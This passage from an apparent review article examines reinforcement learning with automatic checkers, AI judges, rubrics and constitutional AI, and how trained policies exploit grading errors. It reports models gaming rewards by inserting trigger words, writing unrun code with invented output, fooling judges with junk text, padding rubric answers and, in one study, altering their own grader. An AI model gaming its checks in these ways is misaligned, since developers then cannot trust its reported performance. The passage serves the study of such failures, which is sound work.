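Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping. Suppose clipping limits changes in a token's probability to 20%, and the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9. The upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks random pushes upwards. The lower limit is 0.72, and once the probability falls that far, clipping blocks further pushes downwards. Over many updates, habits that are already common become more common. In this Qwen model, one such habit was reasoning by writing code without running it, which happened to go with right answers. Its frequency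 rose from 65% to over 90%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of what RLVR does for these models is make them use code reasoning more.

Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. A third explanation is that a strong model's answers are mostly correct, so random rewards mostly go to correct answers. Poor baselines may also account for some of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no further training.

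Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem of leaked tests by generating new arithmetic problems. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its training on general web text and one from shortly after it had moved on to more specialised material, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Since the problems were new and both versions saw the same answers, neither leaked tests nor answer quality can fully explain the gains, and what the model had already learned made a difference.

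Results varied widely between runs. One of the 16 runs behind the 4.5-point average gain took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, so others must have gained little or lost ground. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, which they could identify only by checking its answers. Selecting a run this way reintroduces some of the information about correctness that the random rewards left out, so the averages are the fairer measure.

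These results make it harder to interpret a higher score on a popular benchmark, whatever the reward was. In Yin and colleagues' runs, training with a preference reward model nearly matched training with a checker on MATH500. The reward model may have recognised correct answers, or perhaps almost any reward would have brought out what that Qwen model could already do.

### Tasks without a checker

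DeepSeek's later model, R1, gives some idea of how far the gains spread. Guo and colleagues first trained it on sample solutions written in a readable, conversational style, then used rule-based rewards for reasoning, then did more supervised training. A final stage combined the rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | Stage with rewards for reasoning | Final stage with added reward models |
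|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.1 → 70.7 | 71.2 → 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 → 28.2 | 24.9 → 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

The reasoning stage raised scores on science and factual questions, but some of the gain only made up for an earlier loss. R1-Zero had scored 75.8 on GPQA and 30.3 on SimpleQA, and the sample solutions had lowered both scores. These questions also have definite answers, so the gains are weak evidence about tasks that no program can check. On open-ended requests, the reasoning stage modestly raised the score on one test and lowered it on the other.

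Nearly all of the improvement on open-ended requests came from other stages, especially the last. Even that gain should be given less weight, because DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 comparisons that another language model made using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the training rewarded roughly what ArenaHard measures.

Tülu 3 shows the same narrowness on a smaller scale. RLVR improved the smallest model in the targeted areas, but its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The model that Yin and colleagues trained with a checker improved much more on everyday requests, but it had previously been trained only on raw text, so much of that gain may have come from learning to answer questions at all.

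Developers therefore need another source of reward for most of what people ask of a chatbot. Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training longer with these rewards led the model to exploit them. According to Lambert, by late 2026 developers relied heavily on language models to grade tasks that no program can check.

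## Audits of checkers and of models trained on them

Checkers make mistakes too, and a policy trained on their verdicts can learn to depend on those mistakes. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, finds that the kind of error a checker tends to make depends on what it tests and who wrote it. Rules that compare a final answer with a known one err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests and AI judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones.

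### Right answers in an unexpected form

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false rejection without anyone grading an answer. Xin took 4,990 known answers to mathematics problems and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any checker that rejects such a rewrite is wrong. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest-scoring checkers were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and difficult notation caused few.

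Another of the four checkers treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It therefore accepted whole-number answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected them otherwise.

Models don't write these variants equally often, so Xin's figures are not error rates for training. *Checking the Checkers* reports some error rates measured on real answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker had a false rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

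An AI judge can recognise unusual forms, but it makes other mistakes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, ran a strict rule-based checker and an AI judge, GPT-5.5, on the same 997 answers. The judge accepted 127 answers (12.7%) that the checker rejected, and rejected only one that the checker accepted. One of the researchers then reviewed 40 of the 127 without seeing either verdict. Six broke off too early to judge, and the other 34 split as follows:

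| Checker's reason for rejecting | Disagreements | Cases reviewed | Checker at fault | Judge at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not parse the answer | 75 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| No final answer in the required box | 35 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Not equal to the reference answer | 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the checker reported a parsing error, the fault was almost always on the checker's side. In six of the 34 cases, the reference answer was defective. Extrapolating to all 127 disagreements puts the checker's side at fault in about 87 (8.7% of all answers) and the judge at fault in about 40 (4.0%). These estimates rest on a small sample and one reviewer, and they depend heavily on the problems. The two graders disagreed on 18% of answers to problems whose answers take many forms, but on less than 1% of answers to AIME problems, where every answer is a whole number.

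The judge was right more often, but its mistakes could do more harm in training. In eight of its ten errors, it gave credit to an answer whose reasoning stopped before reaching a result. Rewarding such answers weakens the incentive for a policy to complete its reasoning.

### How each error changes training

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO answers 17 × 24 four times. The table gives the advantages under an accurate checker, one that rejects any answer ending in a full stop, and one that accepts anything within 3% of 408:

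| Answer | Accurate checker | Rejects a full stop | Accepts within 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "408" | +1.00 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| "408." | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| "398" | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| "311" | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

The false rejection pushes the policy away from a right answer as hard as from the wrong ones, but only until the policy stops writing the full stop. After that, the checker makes no more mistakes. The false acceptance reinforces 398 as strongly as the correct answer, 408. Once all the policy's answers are within 3% of the exact product, every advantage is zero and nothing pushes them closer.

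*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in two models trained on sums of decimal numbers, using an accurate checker with planted errors. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, learning was delayed, but the models dropped the format and ended up about as accurate as they did without the errors. Progress stopped early when the checker accepted near misses, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave.

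They also had the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and usually still did the sum properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the accurate checker. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. How easily the policy could produce the word, and whether doing so interfered with the arithmetic, mattered more than the checker's error rate at the start of training, which did not predict the outcome.

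Random errors are less dangerous because a policy can't learn to cause them. If a checker wrongly rejects 20% of right answers and wrongly accepts 10% of wrong ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but still points the right way:

average reward gap = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

Random errors therefore mostly slow learning, as long as the gap stays above zero. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, against 75.9% with correct rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, which the formula doesn't explain.

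### Weak tests and lenient judges

If unit tests accept a wrong program once, they accept it every time, so their errors don't average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much this matters, using preregistered main analyses. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming exercises from the MBPP collection. Some runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and others used a separate set of about a hundred.

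The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with them did only 0.20 points worse on new exercises. Zhang examined the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of quirks in the tests. The untrained model had already written the same kinds of wrong program, and their share did not grow during training.

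This is good evidence that weak tests can be fairly harmless, at least for small models over 400 steps. The finding may not hold for harder tasks, since the two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used produced programs that misled human evaluators. Stronger models can also search more actively for weaknesses in the tests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults.

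AI judges can fail much more dramatically. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy trained against a fine-tuned judge learned to fool it with a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text. In another study, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Over-optimised preference reward models fail similarly, but here the judge had the correct answer to compare against.

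Cheating becomes easier still when a policy can alter the program that grades it. *Checking the Checkers* describes a small model that learned to alter its grader in 99.9% of its attempts at programming problems, while its real success rate fell to 1.2%. In another study, only two of eight models learned to cheat without first seeing examples. Zhang cites 2025 research on reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as finding that a model that learns to cheat can go on to misbehave more broadly. The wrong programs in Zhang's work looked like honest attempts, and there is no evidence that rewarding such programs has the same effect.

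### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A checker can judge every final answer correctly and still reward bad reasoning. In a physics example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model comparing two pairs of magnets chose the correct option, but it had concluded that one pair attracted each other when the picture showed two south poles, which repel.

Studies differ on how often models give right answers with invalid reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with the reference solutions. They found that such cases were extremely rare for every model.

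*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five models got between 31% and 63% of the problems with a final answer right. Human graders judged at most 14% of each model's solutions with right answers to be fully correct, and none for three of the models. However, the samples seem to have been small. OpenAI's o1 got 30.8% of the answers right, and 12.5% of those had a sound solution, which would fit 8 right answers out of 26 and one sound solution.

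Much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the problems and how easy their answers are to guess. Let s be the chance that a model reasons soundly, and g the chance that it gets the right answer when it doesn't. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer, then

unsound share of right answers = (1 − s) × g / (s + (1 − s) × g)

On a routine problem, s might be 0.9 and g 0.02, which makes the share 0.2%. On an Olympiad problem, s might be 0.05 and g 0.4, which makes the share 88%. Olympiad answers can be easy to guess. If a problem asks for every function that satisfies some equation, a model can try a few simple ones, see that f(x) = kx works, and stop before the difficult part, which is proving that there are no others.

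Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Besides mathematics, they tested models on choosing the better of two answers, where a guess is right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%. The formula gives 33% when s and g are both 0.5.

The two mathematics studies also graded solutions differently. Mahdavi and colleagues' graders had won national Olympiad medals or had relevant doctoral training, and they did not count a solution as correct if it left out a crucial step. An AI grader with a reference solution may overlook such gaps. *QEDBENCH* describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 giving 0.9 out of 1 to a proof that lacked a necessary assumption. Leniency probably doesn't explain most of the difference, though, because Mahdavi and colleagues say that on easier tests such as MATH, a right answer and a sound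 solution usually go together.

The gap has also narrowed since those early-2025 models. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts grade over 5,000 AI-written proofs. On competition problems with final answers, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for o3 when a valid proof was also required. Two models can therefore score similarly on final answers but differ considerably in their reasoning.

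Multiple-choice science questions probably fall in between. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), an AI auditor rejected the reasoning behind 34 of 105 answers to graduate-level questions, although a system that checks individual steps had certified them. Of those 34 answers, 25 were right. No person checked the auditor's judgments, and the auditor saw only an abridged version of the reasoning.

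An outcome reward does not distinguish good explanations from bad ones that reach the same result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this for decisions governed by written rules, where a program can determine which reasons mattered. A checker that looked only at the decision picked the wrong explanation 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that such rewards encouraged their models to invent theorems, one of the most common faults they found, but they did not test this.

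### Reasoning that the final answer ignores

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, show that training can also break the link between a model's reasoning and its answer. They turned grade-school mathematics problems into questions with four options and always made A the correct one. The reward was right on every example, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

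When the researchers shuffled the options in the test, many of the smaller models kept choosing A. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would give, while the same model trained on shuffled options got 67%. The model that kept choosing A had often still solved the problem. In 29% of its responses, the last number in the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong, compared with 0.2% after ordinary training.

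The size of the effect is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share was 19% according to the program and 66% according to an AI judge. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B did not. Some models also used it in other subjects, and 200 steps of training on shuffled options did not always remove it. Shuffling the options from the start would have prevented this problem, but developers can remove only the patterns they know about.

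A reward model that reads the reasoning can be an unreliable safeguard. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested two leading such models on responses from models that had learned to use hidden hints. They called a response a shortcut if it depended on the hint and faithful if it didn't, and balanced the data so that right and wrong answers of both kinds were equally common. Among the responses that the reward models accepted, the share of right answers was higher than the share of faithful ones by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in programming. The researchers conclude that reward models favour plausible shortcut reasoning, because an explanation written to fit a known answer often reads more smoothly than a real attempt.

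The gap between the two shares is weaker evidence than it looks. It equals the accepted right answers that used a shortcut minus the accepted wrong answers that didn't. Any reward model that scores right answers higher will have such a gap, even if its scores don't depend on how the model reached them. The figures do show that these reward models accept many answers that used shortcuts, which is unsurprising when the evidence of a shortcut isn't in the text.

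Zhang and colleagues therefore interrupted a model after each reasoning step, made it answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities were. Models that used a hint tended to settle on an answer early. Adding a warning to the suspicious responses raised the faithfulness of the reward models' choices by 8.28% and left accuracy about the same. Nobody has yet ruled out that a policy trained against this signal would learn to hide its early confidence.

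### Repairs

The obvious repair for programming is more thorough hidden tests. In Zhang's experiment, stronger tests removed the inflated reward, though at that scale they added little ability. Developers can get some of the benefit by strengthening only some of the tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise before training, and these samples predicted well on which exercises wrong programs would later earn rewards. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these false acceptances. Having a language model write the new tests is risky. In one audit that *Checking the Checkers* cites, 61.9% of such tests rejected the correct solution.

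For mathematics, developers can combine rules with a judge. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small language model to reconsider only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. Another combination of rules and a model gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. More accurate checking doesn't always help this much. One checker was far more accurate than the standard rules but added only 0.8 points.

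Wang, Ma and colleagues' figures suggest a way to combine the two. If the judge could overturn any rejection, it would correct about 87 mistakes and introduce about 40. If it could overturn a rejection only when the answer had a final result in the required box, it would still correct about 83 and introduce only about 9. These numbers are rough because so few cases were reviewed, but the rule is simple and blocks most of the credit for unfinished work.

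Developers can also train a judge to resist phrases that fool it. In one experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, training a judge on such phrases prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judge in 9–31% of cases. Only seven of the 58 studies tested any defence against learnable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, and each used a single task or a few models.

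Checkers built for a narrow purpose can be very accurate. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses a separate program for each theorem to test whether a proposed counterexample works. One of its authors reviewed 177 verdicts and agreed with 173. A policy can exploit even formal verification by changing the claim it is supposed to prove or telling the system to accept a step without proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) checks for both before giving any reward and penalises the whole submission if it finds either.

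All these repairs depend on someone anticipating the error. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that ordinary training does not, in general, provide enough information to detect false acceptances, because a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one. They propose auditing whether some of the answers are actually correct and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased right answers.

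How much auditing a developer needs depends on the kind of error the checker makes. Egashira and colleagues switched from a faulty checker to an accurate one at regular intervals during training. Using the accurate checker every tenth step was enough that learning was only delayed where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required the accurate checker every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the word that fooled the faulty checker.

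## AI feedback guided by written principles

No checker exists for most of what people ask a chatbot. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in 2022 that developers could instead write down what makes an answer good and have a language model apply it. They tested this method, constitutional AI, on harmful requests and measured only harmlessness and helpfulness. Later researchers extended the idea to subjects where answers can be right or wrong.

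### How constitutional AI works

The method starts with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, which will therefore also help with harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and collected 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

In the first stage, the model corrects itself:

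1. The model answers a prompt, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The developers draw a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its answer by it. The model might reply that using the neighbour's wifi is an invasion of privacy.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer to remove the harm, then repeat the last two steps until they have four revisions.
4. They train a second model, which has so far seen only raw text, to imitate the revised answers along with ordinary helpful ones.

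The second stage is RLHF with an AI rater. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model compares them using a randomly drawn principle. One principle is to pick the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label is the probability the rater gives to each answer, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to 182,831 of these comparisons and to 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, all judged by people. They then trained the policy against this reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

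Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models found them less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The new models also explained their objections instead of refusing to discuss a subject. But the comparison didn't isolate the effect of switching from human to AI labels. Bai and colleagues had collected the human labels earlier, under instructions that rewarded evasive answers, and they told the crowdworkers in the new test to prefer answers that weren't evasive.

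The method seems harder to apply to correctness than to harmlessness. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were less harmful. An overstated worry about harm can make an answer safer, but a mistaken objection to a proof can lead the model to replace a correct step with a wrong one.

The labels also lost information about how much better one answer was than the other. When the AI rater reasoned before choosing, it gave almost every choice a probability near 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the rater's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, however large the real difference is. Policies trained for too long still exploited the reward model, for example by telling users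 "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most harmful prompts.

### AI labels in place of human ones

Bai and colleagues did not train matching models on AI and human labels to compare them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the general name for RLHF with an AI rater. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label pairs of answers, and then trained small policies on either its labels or people's. Human evaluators judged the results:

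| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. On summaries, they matched the human choice for 78% of pairs, while people in the same dataset agreed with each other 73–77% of the time, but Lee and colleagues had kept only the pairs on which the human rater was confident.

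This result helped to establish AI labels as a normal substitute for human ones. Lambert describes how developers later used the same AI judges for evaluation, and more recently for rewards in subjects where no program can check the answer. But Lee and colleagues measured success mainly by what people preferred, so they showed that AI labels can match human labels, including any faults the two share. They also ran a small blind test of 70 summaries, which included accuracy, and found no significant difference between the two policies. They did not test mathematics or programming. Agreement with human choices also depended on the AI rater's size, and the smallest version of PaLM 2 matched the human choice on only 63% of summary pairs.

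### What a principle leaves to the judge

Developers can read 16 principles, argue about them, change one and relabel the data without hiring anyone, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of human choices and work out what they reward. The same AI model also labels every pair of responses, so the labels don't depend on which rater saw the pair, though they can depend on which principle the developers drew for it.

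The label is still a comparison. A principle such as "prefer the correct solution" doesn't help the judge find out which solution is correct.

Suppose a policy solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems and writes two independent solutions to each of 1,000 of them. If the problems are equally hard, both solutions will be right for about 90, exactly one for 420 and neither for 490. The judge follows the principle faithfully and picks the right solution in 80% of the mixed pairs. The preference data will then look like this:

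| Pair | Number | Chosen solution right | Chosen solution wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| One right | 420 | 336 | 84 |
| Both wrong | 490 | 0 | 490 |
| Total | 1,000 | 426 | 574 |

The chosen solution is wrong in 57% of the data. A perfect judge would lower this only to 49%, because most of the wrong choices come from pairs in which both solutions are wrong. The principle gives the judge no reason to prefer either solution in those pairs, so it has to decide on other grounds, such as which solution is neater or closer to correct. A developer could let the judge declare a tie, but the judge would have to detect that both solutions were wrong.

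Training on these data can still help. If the judge's 84 mistakes have nothing in common and its other choices ignore style, the reward model will score right solutions log(336/84), or about 1.4 points, above wrong ones. With β at 1, the best policy would then be right 63% of the time. But if the 84 wrong winners all cite an impressive theorem that doesn't apply, the policy learns to cite it, even though the judge is right on 80% of mixed pairs. Relying on one consistent judge makes this worse, because no other rater's mistakes can cancel its own.

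### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can make the principles much more specific by writing a new list for each question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. A language model read each question with a reference answer and wrote a rubric, a weighted checklist of criteria. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the policy's answers by it. In the simplest version, the reward is

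reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

An essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9. For example, one question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 units, but the recommended dose is only about 150 over the first four hours, for safety. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the recommended dose), three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3.

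A judge using a rubric scores each answer separately, so two bad answers can both get low scores. GRPO, which Gunjal and colleagues used, then subtracts the group's average from each score, but a developer can still use the original scores to discard questions or withhold answers. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a rubric whose only criterion is a match with the known answer gives the same reward as RLVR.

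They tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In these runs the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score, which generally worked better than adding up weights:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with reference answer | 31.7% |
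| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric written without one, and using both worked best. Rubrics therefore seem to help partly by organising the judge's work and partly by giving it information about the correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same general criteria for every question, such as whether the answer contains correct information. This did worse than using rubrics written for each question. Of these experiments, it comes closest to testing a principle like "prefer the correct solution".

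The policies also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. The best rubric method scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's unaided score. These results are better evidence about correctness than the HealthBench results, because in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers.

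### How policies exploit a rubric

GPT-4o-mini was an easy judge to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with it and another with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

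Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer didn't say, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. A solution that names the right method but skips the hard step could benefit from any of these mistakes.

A stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but those who compared answers without it preferred the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained policy's answers had become more complete but less factually correct. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a policy gains by adding claims and may lose nothing if they are false.

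A weighted sum also lets a policy make up for a serious mistake with easy points. In the bicarbonate example, an answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose still earns 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81% of the full reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect of such trade-offs in medical training. A small model's score on detailed rubric criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

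The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If the formula, the dose, the calculation and the reason for caution formed one group in the bicarbonate rubric, the answer with the wrong dose would earn 1.9 out of 5.3, or 36%. In the experiments, each group also had a fault that cancelled its credit, such as delaying urgent care. Together the two changes raised the detailed score to 35.0 and the physicians' score to 36.8. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because the untrained model gave cautious answers that left a lot out.

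### Judges that write their own principles

Writing a good rubric for every question takes reference answers or experts, so researchers have tried having the judge write its own. In the DeepSeek paper *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested judges without special training. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o chose the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to the known verdict, its accuracy rose to 77.8%.

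They then trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, to write principles suited to the question, criticise each answer by them and give it a score from 1 to 10. The judge earned a reward of 1 if the answer known to be best got the highest score, and −1 otherwise. So the principles were free, but the training still depended on labels from outside. Liu and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary reward model trained from the same starting model on compatible data:

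| Reward model | Average of four benchmarks | Part that tests correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| Judge that writes principles | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| The same, combining 32 attempts | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| The same, with another model selecting the attempts to count | 72.8 | 63.2 |

The judge became better overall when it wrote principles, but worse at recognising correct answers, and 32 attempts did not close the gap. Principles may help most when it is unclear what a good answer should contain. For a mathematics problem, this is already clear, and the hard part is checking the answer.

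A judge rewarded only for its final verdict can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. They therefore added a second reward for correct verdicts whose critiques matched a person's main points. This made the judge's choices more accurate than training on verdicts alone did. Because such critiques are scarce, they trained another model to predict the second reward for examples that lacked a human critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) develops this approach by having a model learn from a few human critiques how to write a rubric for checking the judge's critiques.

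Researchers have also let a policy grade itself. Lee and colleagues used scores from a small PaLM 2 model to train an identical copy, and people preferred the trained copy's helpful replies to the original's 66% of the time. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy researches each question and writes the rubrics for its own training.

Self-grading can also fail. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with Qwen3-8B as the judge, and the policy ended up worse than before training. The judge's measured accuracy would not have predicted this. Its agreement with leading models was about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as that of Gemma 4 26B, which trained one of the best policies in the study. Plesner and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that a judge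 is easier to exploit when it shares the policy's misconceptions.

### Errors that judges share

Judges from different companies share many errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. They expected the two designs to make different mistakes. They took 84 of Jev's most confident verdicts that disagreed with human raters and checked how three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so 94.8% of the time. For a second model of Jev's type, the figure was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected.

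Some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. The items were mostly essays, conversations and other everyday writing, and the human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 items that several people had rated. One test set, made up of written chemistry answers graded by teaching assistants, comes closer to testing correctness. On that set, the three language models matched the teaching assistants on 76–79% of the criteria.

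Adding a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes therefore gains little. When Rao and Callison-Burch had panels of judges vote, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best member. They also passed Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model. This saved money but, with the cheaper language models, beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Shared errors also affect measurements of exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as wrongly credited only when three other language models all rejected it, so they would have missed any false acceptance that even one of the three shared with the training judge.

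### Where no checker exists

Written principles are most useful for tasks that would otherwise rely on human comparisons, such as judging whether a refusal is tactful or a summary covers the right points. People choose the standards for these judgments, and writing the standards down lets others criticize them. On such tasks, AI judges have matched human labels at a fraction of the cost, and they did better in the test on harmful requests.

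The judges can also be inexpensive. Plesner and colleagues trained policies on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a range of judges, then had three leading models grade the results. Gemma 4 26B came within 1 point of the best judge on average and produced 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical answers with it cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a judge in advance might do worse. The weakest judges harmed some policies. The final graders also used the same kind of rubric as the training judges, so the study can't detect the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found, where an answer meets more of the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention.

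That problem is a reason not to rely on principles alone for correctness. A judge can count the claims in an answer more easily than it can verify them, and training rewards whatever the judge accepts. Reference answers give the judge knowledge it lacks, which a clearer principle doesn't do, and they account for much of the success of rubrics in medicine and science. But if a reference answer has a definite result, a checker can often compare the model's answer with it directly.

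### Combining principles with a checker

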